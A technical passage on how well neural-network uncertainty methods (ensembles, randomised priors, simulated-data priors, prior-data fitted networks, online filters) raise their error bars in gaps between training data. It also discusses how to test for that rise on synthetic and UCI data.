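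## Uncertainty as disagreement between functions: ensembles, random priors and simulated data

Linearised Laplace gets its error bars from the surroundings of a single trained network. A deep ensemble uses several networks, trained separately, and takes the variance of their predictions at an input as the epistemic variance there. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks. Each one learns from the whole dataset, but starts from its own random weights and goes through the data in its own random order. It outputs a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), and the total variance of an ensemble of M networks is

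(1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. Only the second term measures disagreement. On noisy samples from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got better error bars by learning the noise variance than from disagreement alone, so an ensemble's good score may owe a lot to the first term. In a gap, no observations check the learned noise.

Training makes the networks agree at the observations, but the training objective does not depend on their predictions in a gap. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing an input with the training inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

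### What random starting weights contribute

The three-weight network from the section on independent weights, with observations at −1 and 1, shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose every weight starts from an independent Gaussian with variance s², and gradient descent runs until the network fits both observations exactly. One combination of the weights changes the curve between the observations but not at them. Training does not change this combination, so each network keeps its random starting value. Across trained networks, the variance of the predictions is zero at both observations and s²/3 at 0.

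Exact inference without noise gives the same formula with the prior variance in place of s². Young (2026) derives this kind of result for linear models that fit their data exactly in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The ensemble's variance has the right shape, but its size depends on the variance of the starting weights. If the starting weights have a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the error bars at 0 are ten times too narrow. People usually choose starting weights to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about the function.

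In linear regression, a penalty on squared weights removes even this disagreement. The loss then has a single minimum, which every member of the ensemble reaches wherever it starts, so the ensemble is one model repeated. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) object to relying on random starts for this reason in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*. Real networks have many minima, so the members of a penalised ensemble can still disagree, but their disagreement depends on which minima training reaches. Haußmann and colleagues classify this as training variability, which better optimisation would reduce. An optimiser that always found the same best solution would eliminate it, even though the gap would still contain no data.

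For infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the trained function in closed form:

f(x) = f₀(x) − a(x)ᵀ[f₀(X) − y], with a(x)ᵀ = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Here f₀ is the random function at the start of training, y is the list of observed outputs, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Training interpolates the errors of f₀ at the observed inputs and subtracts the result from f₀. The remaining random part is f₀(x) − a(x)ᵀf₀(X), which is zero at every observed input and usually nonzero in between.

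The posterior variance of a Gaussian process (GP) is the smallest variance the same expression can have over all choices of the coefficients a(x). An ensemble of wide networks whose starting weights come from the prior therefore never has less variance than the posterior of the limiting GP with noise-free observations. For the one-layer ReLU kernel used earlier, with observations at −1 and 1, the variance at 0 is 0.081 for the GP and 0.084 for the ensemble.

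The ensemble is still not the posterior of any GP, because its starting functions have one kernel and its training dynamics have another. He et al. fix this by adding a fixed random function to each network, chosen so that the starting functions also have the training kernel, Θ. The trained networks are then exact posterior samples for a GP with that kernel. He et al. prove that this makes predictions more conservative than an ordinary ensemble's. In the same example, the variance at 0 rises from 0.084 to 0.31, with no change in the data or the architecture.

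The variance of a finite ensemble can differ from that of the matching Gaussian process (GP). *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows this for models that combine random, untrained features. With 200 ReLU features and six observations, the two variances differed substantially across the input range. The Bayesian interpretation holds if the features are Gaussian, which ReLU outputs are not.

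In applications, networks trained from different starting points do not always learn different functions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), nine of ten networks had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on held-out simulations of a bumper beam, and the ensemble's error bars were far too narrow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks gave almost identical predictions, which it calls "epistemic collapse".

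Other results favour ensembles. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained 40 small networks to reproduce a turbulence model. In both of their tests outside the training range, the ensemble had a better log-likelihood than dropout, variational inference or a GP. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the posterior, because every member sits at a mode. It also notes that ensembling strategies with convergence guarantees do not beat ordinary ones in practice. These results are good evidence that ensembles predict well, but they don't establish how large an ensemble's variance should be in a gap.

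### Why resampling the data does not fill the gap

Bootstrapping is an older way to make models differ. Each member trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the original data, which on average contains about 63% of the distinct points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse, and attributed this to the lost data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) similarly reports that image segmentation networks trained on different subsets of the data were less well calibrated than networks that differed only in their random starts.

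No resample contains an observation in the gap, so the ensemble members can differ there only because they were trained on different resamples or started from different random weights. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives an extreme case. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample consists of zeros, and all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations absent from the data.

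### Adding a random draw from the prior

Osband and colleagues start from linear regression, where a simple procedure produces exact posterior samples. The outputs are y = Xθ plus noise of variance σ², and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior of variance λ.

1. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to every observed output, giving ỹ.
2. Draw a weight vector θ̃ from the prior.
3. Find the θ that minimises ‖ỹ − Xθ‖² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖².

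Setting the gradient to zero gives

θ = S(Xᵀỹ/σ² + θ̃/λ), with S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

S is the exact posterior covariance. The two terms in brackets are independent, with covariances XᵀX/σ² and I/λ, which add up to S⁻¹. θ therefore has covariance S S⁻¹ S = S and mean equal to the posterior mean. Since θ is also Gaussian, it is an exact posterior sample.

The three-weight network is linear in its weights, so we can see what each source of randomness contributes. The noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1, as before.

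| What differs between members | Variance at −1 and 1 | Variance at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts only, with a weight penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Noise added to the outputs | 0.0099 | 0.0022 |
| Random draw from the prior | 0.0001 | 0.3333 |
| Both noise and prior draw | 0.0099 | 0.3355 |

Perturbing the outputs alone gives the right variance at the data, but the variance falls in the gap because the prediction there averages two independent errors. Nearly all of the rise in the gap comes from the prior draw. Dwaracherla and colleagues extend the exact result to noise that varies with the input. They also prove that an unbiased ensemble with prior draws but no perturbed outputs has an unavoidable error unless the data are equally informative about every direction in weight space. Data with a gap often carry almost no information about some directions.

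To apply the idea to neural networks, Osband and colleagues build each member from two networks:

fₖ(x) + β pₖ(x)

The prior function pₖ is a fixed random network scaled by β. Training adjusts only fₖ, so that fₖ + βpₖ fits the data. At the observations, fₖ learns to cancel the prior function. In the gap, fₖ can cancel only the part it extrapolates from the observations, and the rest remains as disagreement between ensemble members. If pₖ is almost straight across the gap, fₖ may therefore cancel it there too and remove its effect on the variance. The prior function can raise the variance in the gap only if it varies there in ways that can't be predicted from its values at the edges.

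The linear procedure pulls the weights towards a random draw instead of adding a function. The two are equivalent in linear regression, but in exploration experiments with networks the added function worked far better. Osband and colleagues suggest this is because a network has so many weights and so few outputs, so a prior is easier to enforce on the output. The method is no longer exact for networks, and they leave open which prior functions are appropriate. The user must also choose the prior's scale, β. Doubling β quadruples the prior's contribution to the variance in the gap, as long as fₖ responds roughly linearly to the values it must cancel.

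### Invented observations

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, by Sumit Vashishtha, gets disagreement from invented data instead of added functions. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions, and here it describes uncertainty about the source of the data. A number α sets how strongly the base measure, the modeller's initial guess at that source, counts against the observations. One posterior sample takes four steps:

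1. Draw a set of invented inputs and outputs from the base measure.
2. Draw random weights that divide a total of 1 among the real and invented observations.
3. Train a network to minimise the weighted error on all of them.
4. Repeat with new invented points and new weights to get another network.

With n real observations, the simulated ones receive an average share of (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) of the weight. Real observations dominate the fit where they are plentiful, but in a gap only the simulated points constrain the fit, and each network fits different ones. If α shrinks to zero, only random reweighting of the real data remains, and the method fails on DeepSea, an exploration task that both the full version and randomised priors can solve.

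Vashishtha tested the method on a ring of data with an empty centre. The 300 inputs lie between 1.3 and 2.45 units from the centre of a square, and the output is a cosine of the distance from the centre, plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. The 50 invented inputs are uniform over the whole square, and their outputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. With α = 10, the invented points get about 3.5% of the weight on average. About six of the 50 fall in the void, defined as the region within one unit of the centre.

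Each method produced ten predictions per input from networks with three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. The score is the mutual information between a noisy observation and the choice of network, measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms:

score = ½ ln(1 + V(x)/0.3²)

where V(x) is the variance of the predictions. The last two columns of the table convert the scores back into standard deviations. These are only typical values, because each score describes a whole region.

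| Method | Centre, nats | Data, nats | Centre, std. dev. | Data, std. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process | 1.41 | 0.18 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Randomised priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Variational inference was slightly more certain where there were no data than at the data. Dropout's uncertainty rose modestly, which the theorem about networks with one hidden layer does not rule out for networks with three hidden layers. The ordinary ensemble's score rose to 4.8 times its value at the data, compared with 3.8 times for randomised priors. Small differences in the table mean little, because a variance estimated from ten Gaussian draws has a standard error of about 47%. This error is too small to explain the lead of the Dirichlet-process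 method.

### Is the rise there by assumption?

One objection is that the new method is uncertain in the centre because it was given contradictory observations there. Its standard deviation there is 1.19, not far below the 1.5 chosen for the invented outputs. Halving this value would presumably lower the first number in the table, just as a larger β would raise the figure for randomised priors. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on these two scale settings.

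Much the same objection applies to a GP. If the modeller chooses a prior standard deviation of 1.5 and the length scale is much shorter than the width of the hole, the posterior standard deviation in the middle is also close to 1.5 because of that choice.

However, the assumptions differ in how they connect the gap to the data. A kernel ties the values in the gap to those around it, so the variance rises less in a narrow gap than in a wide one. Under Vashishtha's base measure, each simulated output is independent of its input, the other simulated outputs and the real data, so any smoothness has to come from the network and its training.

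The modeller must also choose which region of the input space the base measure covers. The paper notes that the posterior can give weight only to places within this region, so inputs outside it get no simulated observations. Covering a gap in the data is easy when the inputs have two dimensions and harder when they have hundreds.

More data elsewhere can also reduce the influence of the invented points. With 30,000 observations on the ring instead of 300, the invented points would share about 0.04% of the weight, even though the centre would be as empty as before. A sufficiently flexible network trained to convergence could still fit them, but ordinary training might leave them mostly unfitted. In reinforcement learning, Vashishtha calls this "prior swamping" and avoids it by measuring how surprising the observations are instead of counting them.

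I don't think the objection invalidates the method, since every justified rise in variance depends on a prior. It does weaken the ring test, which shows that the networks respond to invented points but not that the response is the right size. The test includes neither Hamiltonian Monte Carlo nor a GP as a reference, so we can't tell whether 1.41 nats is too high or 0.29 is too low. The noiseless function on the ring stays between −1 and 1, but a band of two standard deviations in the centre would extend about 2.4 in each direction.

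### Random indices and repulsion

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. An epinet is a small network that is added to a large one and takes a random index z as an extra input, so that the prediction changes with z. Running the model with many values of z gives many functions without storing many large networks. In *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) explain the general framework, in which the distribution of z stays fixed and training makes predictions depend less on z as data accumulate. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of a member.

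Guilhoto and colleagues argue that predictions can remain sensitive to z at unfamiliar inputs because the data do not constrain them there. But a network that learns to ignore z at the observations may also ignore it in a gap, just as the members of an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same way. A fixed random function of x and z would prevent this in the same way as a randomised prior.

Repulsive ensembles add a term to the training objective that pushes members apart. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), different versions measure the distance between members in their weights, features, outputs or gradients with respect to the input. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) motivates the approach by noting that an ordinary ensemble is not guaranteed to sample from the right distribution.

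The distance used to push ensemble members apart can affect whether they disagree in a gap. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its function, so two members can be far apart in weight space and still give the same output everywhere. Measuring distance between outputs avoids this, but only at the inputs where they are compared. If these are all training inputs, the repulsion has no direct effect in the gap. Spreading them over the domain would fix that, but requires choosing a region, as with invented observations.

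### Learning the predictive distribution from simulated datasets

All of these methods have to get uncertainty in a gap from an objective that contains no observations there. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, avoid this by training on simulated datasets, where the answers in the gap are known. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. To train it, they repeatedly draw a function from a chosen prior, generate a dataset from it, hide some of the outputs and have a transformer predict them from the rest. The transformer takes the whole dataset as input and returns a histogram over possible outputs. The loss is

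−log q(y | x, D)

averaged over simulated datasets D and hidden points (x, y). Müller and colleagues show that this equals the average cross-entropy between the exact predictive distribution and q, so a flexible enough network that minimises it gives the exact answer. Error bars that are too narrow in a gap raise the loss whenever a hidden point falls there. After training, the network handles a new dataset in a single pass without any further fitting.

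The most direct evidence about gaps in the data comes from a one-dimensional test with a GP prior and two observations. As the query point moved from 0 to 1, the transformer's means and intervals were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact ones. If the training functions vary in length scale, the method can also average over many length scales, as the earlier example did over three. With such a prior, Müller and colleagues' transformer approximated the true predictive distribution more closely than fitting a single set of kernel parameters or sampling them did, and it was more than 200 times faster.

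A simulated dataset with two observations almost always has a gap between them, but larger datasets with a gap may be rare in training. Müller and colleagues drew their simulated inputs uniformly, and the chance that 20 uniform inputs all miss the middle third of an interval is about 0.03%. A network could therefore do badly on such datasets with little effect on its average loss. Someone who cares about gaps could simulate more datasets that have them.

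Later work has applied these networks to Bayesian optimisation, tabular data and causal inference, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) cites further versions for RNA folding and genomic prediction. These uses extend the approach well beyond toy problems, but they do not test the variance in a gap.

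Training several such networks and comparing them is a poor way to measure their uncertainty. Young proves that their disagreement goes to zero as training succeeds, even if the true epistemic uncertainty does not. In the simplest example, every training input is 0, and the label at input 1 is fixed by a hidden coin flip that the data contain no information about. Every well-trained network gives each outcome a probability of one half at input 1. The networks therefore agree perfectly, although the epistemic uncertainty there is one bit and a single observation would remove it.

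## How to test for the rise, from one dimension to real data

To judge a method's error bars in a gap, we need to know how wide they should be. We cannot determine this from held-out observations alone, because a network with narrow error bars sometimes predicts those observations well by chance. It helps to start with artificial problems, where exact inference is possible, and then move to real data.

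### A procedure for one input

The sine-wave experiment by Foong, Li and colleagues contains nearly everything such a test needs. Written out as a procedure, with a few precautions added, it looks like this:

1. Put the observations in two clusters with a gap between them. Repeat the test with the gap moved to one side.
2. Give every method the same prior and the true noise variance.
3. Compute a reference under that prior. The limiting Gaussian process (GP) gives one in closed form for a very wide network, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives one for the network itself. If the two agree, both are probably close to exact inference.
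4. Train each method until its predictive variance stops changing, which can take longer than fitting the data.
5. Plot the variance of f(x) without the noise.
6. Divide the variance in the middle of the gap by the larger of the variances at the two clusters. Do the same for the reference.

Any rise gives a ratio above 1. For the three-weight network with one observation on each side and a noise variance of 0.01, the ratio is 34 under exact inference and 0.33 under mean-field variational inference (MFVI). The overconfidence ratio, defined earlier, adds a comparison between a method and the reference at each input.

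The reference needs checking too. For HMC, Foong, Li and colleagues used 5 to 10 small steps per iteration, of size 0.001 to 0.0015. If every weight had unit mass, a weight that the data did not constrain would drift by only about 1.4 over the 20,000 iterations they kept, whereas the prior standard deviation of the input weights was 4. HMC may therefore have explored only part of the posterior, and the correct error bars in the gap could be wider than the plotted ones, which would make MFVI's shortfall larger. For the ReLU version of the experiment, they added the limiting GP, which involves no sampling.

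The error bars for MFVI and HMC came from 100 samples. A variance estimated from 100 independent Gaussian draws has a standard error of about 14%, which is small enough to detect a 34-fold rise but not a 10% one.

### What can fake or hide a rise

The ratio depends strongly on the assumed noise variance. The table gives the exact variances for the three-weight network when we change only this value.

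| Assumed noise variance | Variance at −1 and 1 | Variance at 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 3,334 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.336 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.385 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.8 |

With an assumed noise variance of 1, exact inference shows no rise. With 0.0001, the ratio is very large, but only because the variance at the data is tiny; the variance in the gap is almost the same as in the second row. A paper that reports a ratio should therefore also report the gap variance. Methods that learn the noise during training can also end up with different noise levels, so their ratios may differ even if they treat the gap the same way.

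A mismatched prior can also make the comparison misleading. In the earlier GP example, the variance in the middle of the same gap was 0.96 with a length scale of 0.5 and 0.03 with a length scale of 2. A GP whose length scale is too short would make a network look overconfident even if its inference were exact, and one whose length scale is too long could let a badly overconfident network pass. The reference should therefore use the network's own prior rather than a convenient kernel.

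Stopping training too early can make a test miss a real rise in variance or find a false one. Foong, Li and colleagues started every MFVI variance at 0.00001 and trained for 20,000 passes over the data. A network stopped after a few hundred passes might have narrow error bars in the gap only because its variances had not yet grown.

Stopping an ensemble's training early can hide a rise, because the networks still disagree too much at the data. Take an ensemble of three-weight networks whose starting weights have variance 1. Before training, the variance of their predictions is 2 at each observation and 1 at input 0, so the ratio of the variance at input 0 to the variance at an observation is 0.5. Partway through gradient descent, when the slower of the two fitting errors has shrunk by 39%, the variance is 0.26 at each observation and 0.37 at input 0, and the ratio is 1.4. As training continues,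 the variance at the observations falls to zero and the ratio grows without limit, so the result depends on when we measure it.

The position of the gap matters because, as shown earlier, ReLU units tend to bend near zero. With the priors of Foong, Li and colleagues, about 84% of the bends lie between −1 and 1, and only 2% between 2 and 4. A gap around zero therefore makes the variance more likely to rise under exact inference. The theorem of Foong, Burt and colleagues also limits the variance of a one-layer mean-field network there, so a test with the gap at zero shows the strongest contrast between exact and mean-field inference. Moving the gap to one side shows how much of the contrast depends on the gap's position, although the exact variance may then fall in the gap too, as it did for the observations at 2 and 4.

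### Adding observations outside the gap

A single plot shows the error bars for one dataset. We learn more by adding observations at the clusters and checking whether the variance in the gap stays about the same, since repeated measurements at −1 and 1 provide very little information about a function's value at 0 if the function can bend freely in between.

In the three-weight network, n observations at each of −1 and 1 contribute a precision of 100n on each side, so the exact variance at 0 is

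(1 + 100n) / (1 + 300n)

This is already close to 1/3 with one observation on each side, and more observations bring it closer. MFVI gives the height at 0, which is the weight b, the variance

1 / (1 + 200n)

which falls towards zero, roughly as 1/(200n).

| Observations on each side | Exact variance at 0 | MFVI variance at 0 | Exact variance at the data | MFVI variance at the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
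| 1 | 0.336 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.0149 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.00050 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.000050 | 0.00010 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.0000050 | 0.000010 | 0.000015 |

None of these rows includes an observation at 0. MFVI's variance falls there because, with independent weights, precise predictions at the clusters require a precise b. Collecting more data at the clusters makes the overconfidence worse. The error bars at 0 are 8 times too narrow with one observation on each side, 82 times with a hundred and 258 times with a thousand.

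For MFVI, the ratio of gap variance to data variance stays near one third throughout, so someone who looked only at that ratio would conclude that the problem was stable.

As a control, we can add one observation in the gap. With 100 observations on each side, adding one at 0 reduces the exact variance there by a factor of 34, from 0.333 to 0.0097, but reduces MFVI's variance by only half a percent. If the function can vary freely in the gap, a good method's variance there should fall sharply when data are added in the gap and hardly change when more are added outside it. This check doesn't require an exact reference.

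### A network that learns from one observation at a time

Some methods update a network after each observation and then discard the observation. Duran-Martin and colleagues (2025) designed one such method, HiLoFi (high-rank low-rank filter), for choosing actions as data arrive. In *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, they tested it as observations accumulated.

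HiLoFi adapts the Kalman filter, a classic algorithm for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantity is the network's weights. The algorithm stores a current value for every weight, a full covariance matrix Σ for the last layer, and a low-rank covariance CᵀC for all the layers below. The matrix C has d rows, so the hidden weights can vary in only d directions. For a network with one output, each new pair (x, y) leads to these steps:

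1. Predict ŷ with the current weights, and compute the gradients of the prediction with respect to the last-layer weights, L, and the hidden weights, H.
2. Compute how far y could plausibly be from ŷ. With noise variance R, this variance is S = LΣLᵀ + H CᵀC Hᵀ + R.
3. Compute how strongly each group of weights should react to an error. These gains are K = ΣLᵀ/S for the last layer and CᵀC Hᵀ/S for the hidden layers.
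4. Change each group of weights by its gain times the error y − ŷ.
5. Replace the last layer's Σ with (I − KL) Σ (I − KL)ᵀ + R KKᵀ. Update the hidden covariance in the same way and keep only its d strongest directions.

The full algorithm also lets the weights drift between observations, but Duran-Martin and colleagues set the drift to zero for the one-dimensional test. The epistemic variance at any input is LΣLᵀ + H CᵀC Hᵀ, the same expression as S without the noise.

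The three-weight network shows why this can preserve a rise. Its output is linear in its weights, so the filter is exact if one full covariance matrix covers all three. The variance at 0 starts at 1. An observation at 1 reduces it to 0.50, an observation at −1 reduces it to 0.336, and further observations at those inputs barely change it. The update gives the weights negative correlations, so b can stay uncertain while the predictions at the data become precise.

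For a real network, HiLoFi makes three approximations to this. It linearises the network around weights that are still changing, ignores correlations between the last layer and the rest, and drops all but d directions in the hidden layers. In the four-weight example from the section on linearised Laplace, ignoring correlations between layers reduced the gap variance only from 0.172 to 0.136, but keeping only the directions that the data inform removed the rise. The choice of d is therefore the most likely reason for HiLoFi to miss the rise.

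Duran-Martin and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 units on each observation only once, and assumed no observation noise. The error bars filled the plotted range, from −10 to 10, until about 10 observations had arrived. After 30, they were narrower where there were data. After 120, most of the remaining uncertainty was in the regions without observations.

Even with a full covariance matrix for the last layer, the model showed no uncertainty in the gap when the hidden covariance had rank 1, and the error bars there widened as the rank increased. The assumption of zero noise may be one reason. In a last-layer regression with fixed features, each noise-free observation can eliminate one direction of uncertainty, so 120 observations could eliminate most of the uncertainty in a last layer with roughly 128 weights.

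A variant with a single low-rank covariance for all the weights needed a rank of about 200 to show reasonable uncertainty in the gap. Judging by the layer sizes, that covariance takes about 10 million numbers, compared with 2.5 million for HiLoFi at rank 50. Harrison and colleagues' variational last layer needed about 10,000 passes over the full dataset to converge. But a HiLoFi update takes much more computation than an ordinary gradient step, so HiLoFi reduces computation by a factor far smaller than 10,000. Its main advantage is that it never has to store or revisit old data.

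The paper describes the result as more uncertainty away from the data, "just like a Gaussian process", but it doesn't measure how far the result is from a GP or from HMC. The plots are good evidence that a single pass can produce a rise, but they don't show whether the rise is the right size. This matters in practice because the error bars depend on the rank. If they are wider at rank 50 than at rank 10, a user needs a reference to know whether rank 50 is enough.

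### Held-out gaps in real data

Real datasets rarely fall into two separate clusters, so Foong, Li and colleagues created gaps in nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection long used to compare machine-learning methods. For each input variable, they sorted the rows by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the outer two thirds. A dataset with eight input variables thus gives eight splits. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the training rows, so the tuning never used rows from the gap.

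The standard splits instead choose test rows uniformly at random. Nearly every test row then lies among training rows, so error bars that are too narrow in a gap do not worsen a method's test score.

The table shows average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Higher is better. The point estimate is an ordinary trained network whose error bars include only the noise. "Sampled Laplace" is Laplace run on the original network without linearising it.

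| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| MFVI | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |

MFVI and linearised Laplace scored the same on the standard splits of the energy dataset. On the gap splits, MFVI did about as badly as a point estimate, which is a network with no weight uncertainty. With ReLU units, MFVI did worse than the point estimate on the naval data, scoring −1,962 against −886.

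We can convert these drops in log-likelihood into typical errors if we assume that a method's error bars are well calibrated on the standard splits and keep the same width in the gap. On the naval data, MFVI's drop of 391 would then mean a typical error in the gap of about 28 standard deviations, and linearised Laplace's drop of 22 would mean about 7. This is only a rough guide, because linearised Laplace's error bars presumably did widen, but its score of −15.7 is still poor. It avoided the worst failures on this dataset but did not give reliable error bars.

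Sampled Laplace and full-covariance variational inference scored best on the naval gap splits, but they were among the worst methods on the standard splits. A method with wide error bars everywhere can avoid a terrible score in the gap even if it fits the data badly. Foong, Li and colleagues therefore look for methods that score well on the standard splits and don't fail catastrophically on the gap splits, and only linearised Laplace did both.

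The evidence comes mostly from two of the nine datasets, energy and naval. On the gap splits of the other seven, linearised Laplace and MFVI performed about equally well. Even on energy, MFVI's average was −100 with a standard error of 59, which suggests that a minority of the splits caused most of the poor result.

One reason failures don't appear elsewhere is that each dataset has only one true function. Suppose the function in the three-weight example is a random draw from the exact posterior, and we score both methods on a noisy observation at 0. The expected log-likelihood, averaged over possible functions, is −0.9 for exact inference and −10.4 for MFVI. But if the true value at 0 happens to equal the average prediction, MFVI scores 0.85 and exact inference −0.40. MFVI has the better expected score for about 27% of the possible functions. So when overconfident error bars do no harm on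 a particular dataset, the network's average prediction may just happen to be close to the true function.

The gaps may also be narrow. The middle third of a Gaussian input variable spans only 0.86 standard deviations, and a smooth function may hardly change over that distance. If the variable takes only a few distinct values, the cut can fall among rows with the same value, so some training rows lie where the gap should be.

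Another problem with log-likelihood is that it depends on the average prediction, the noise and the shape of the predictive distribution as well as on the epistemic variance. Ober and Rasmussen's naval scores varied enormously between models with nearly the same average error, which showed how much the noise alone can affect the score. It would help to report the epistemic variance on the held-out third next to its value on ordinary test rows, as in the one-dimensional test.

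### From one input to many

Low-dimensional tests are easy to interpret, but most networks have many inputs, which makes it less obvious what counts as a gap. One approach is to examine the uncertainty along a single line. Foong, Burt and colleagues placed two clusters of data in a five-dimensional input space, with each cluster centred at a random point on a sphere of radius √5. They drew the outputs from the limiting GP with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and plotted the error bars along the line between the two centres.

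Two random directions in five dimensions are at right angles on average. For such a pair, the clusters are about 3.2 apart and the line through them passes about 1.6 from the origin. The theorem on mean-field networks does not cover this case, so it tests whether the problem extends beyond the cases in the proof.

With one hidden layer, the exact GP's uncertainty was higher between the clusters than at the data, while that of MFVI and dropout was often lower. With three hidden layers, MFVI and dropout still underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters, or sometimes gave as much uncertainty at the data as between the clusters. The plots cover only a few random datasets and give no summary statistic, but they make it unlikely that the failure occurs only when the gap is at the origin.

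It is harder to say how often a real prediction falls in a gap between observations. If the input variables are independent, a box covering the middle third of every variable holds one row in 243 with five variables, and one in 4.8 million with fourteen. Foong, Burt and colleagues also warn that the region between the observations may take up little of a high-dimensional space. The gap splits avoid an empty test set by sorting the rows by one variable and holding out the middle third.

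With many independent variables, though, a slab barely isolates its rows. For fourteen variables scaled to variance 1, the average squared distance between two rows is 28. A row in the middle of a Gaussian variable's gap is 0.43 from the edge, which adds only 0.19 to the squared distance. The row was already far from most of the training data, and cutting the gap increases that distance only slightly.

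The naval dataset has 14 input variables, but Foong, Burt and colleagues found that most of its variation is along a single direction. When variables move together like this, holding out the middle third of one also removes much of the middle of the others, so the gap is nearly as clean as in one dimension. This may explain why the naval splits caused such severe failures. It also suggests that the one-dimensional test is more informative about data with few inputs, or with many inputs that vary together, than about data that spread out in every direction.

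### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Many recent tests of regression uncertainty still leave out the gap. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained on a cubic curve over the whole interval from −4 to 4 and tested epistemic uncertainty only beyond its ends. On UCI data, they added Gaussian noise to the test inputs. If the inputs have unit variance, strong noise sends most points outside the data and few into an interior gap. They note that regression, unlike classification, has no widely adopted uncertainty benchmarks. Haußmann and colleagues compared a GP, a mean-field network, a repulsive ensemble and conformal prediction on a one-dimensional curve. All four had similar error bars within the training range and visibly different ones beyond it. Neither one-dimensional test would detect the best-known failure of MFVI, whose error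 bars can widen outside the data but stay narrow in a gap.

The Noisy Sine benchmark, in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), includes gaps. It scores a model by the correlation between its epistemic uncertainty and the sparsity of the training data, measured by a kernel density estimate. It also measures how well the uncertainty separates inputs in the gaps from inputs near data. Neither score depends on the overall size of the error bars. The correlation can also rank models wrongly. In one comparison, a network with sigmoid units had the lower correlation but the more realistic epistemic uncertainty.

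Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, come closest to extending the one-dimensional procedure to real inputs. They keep the inputs of 13 real datasets and replace the outputs with simulated ones. For each task, they draw a function from a known prior, add noise to get the training outputs, and condition the same prior on those outputs to get a reference posterior. They store 1,000 functions from this posterior. Combining the 13 datasets with three kinds of prior (a GP, a sum of decision trees and a small Bayesian neural network), four kinds of noise and two ways of choosing the training inputs gives 312 tasks, with ten random seeds each.

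The simulated outputs solve the problem of having only one true function. They also allow a distinction that a real dataset does not. If a network predicts a(x) and the exact posterior mean is m(x), its expected squared error, apart from noise, is

Var[f(x) | D] + (a(x) − m(x))²

The first term is the exact predictive variance, and the second is the extra error from predicting something other than the exact mean. A network can have the right variance in a gap and still be overconfident about its own prediction, because that prediction differs from the exact mean.

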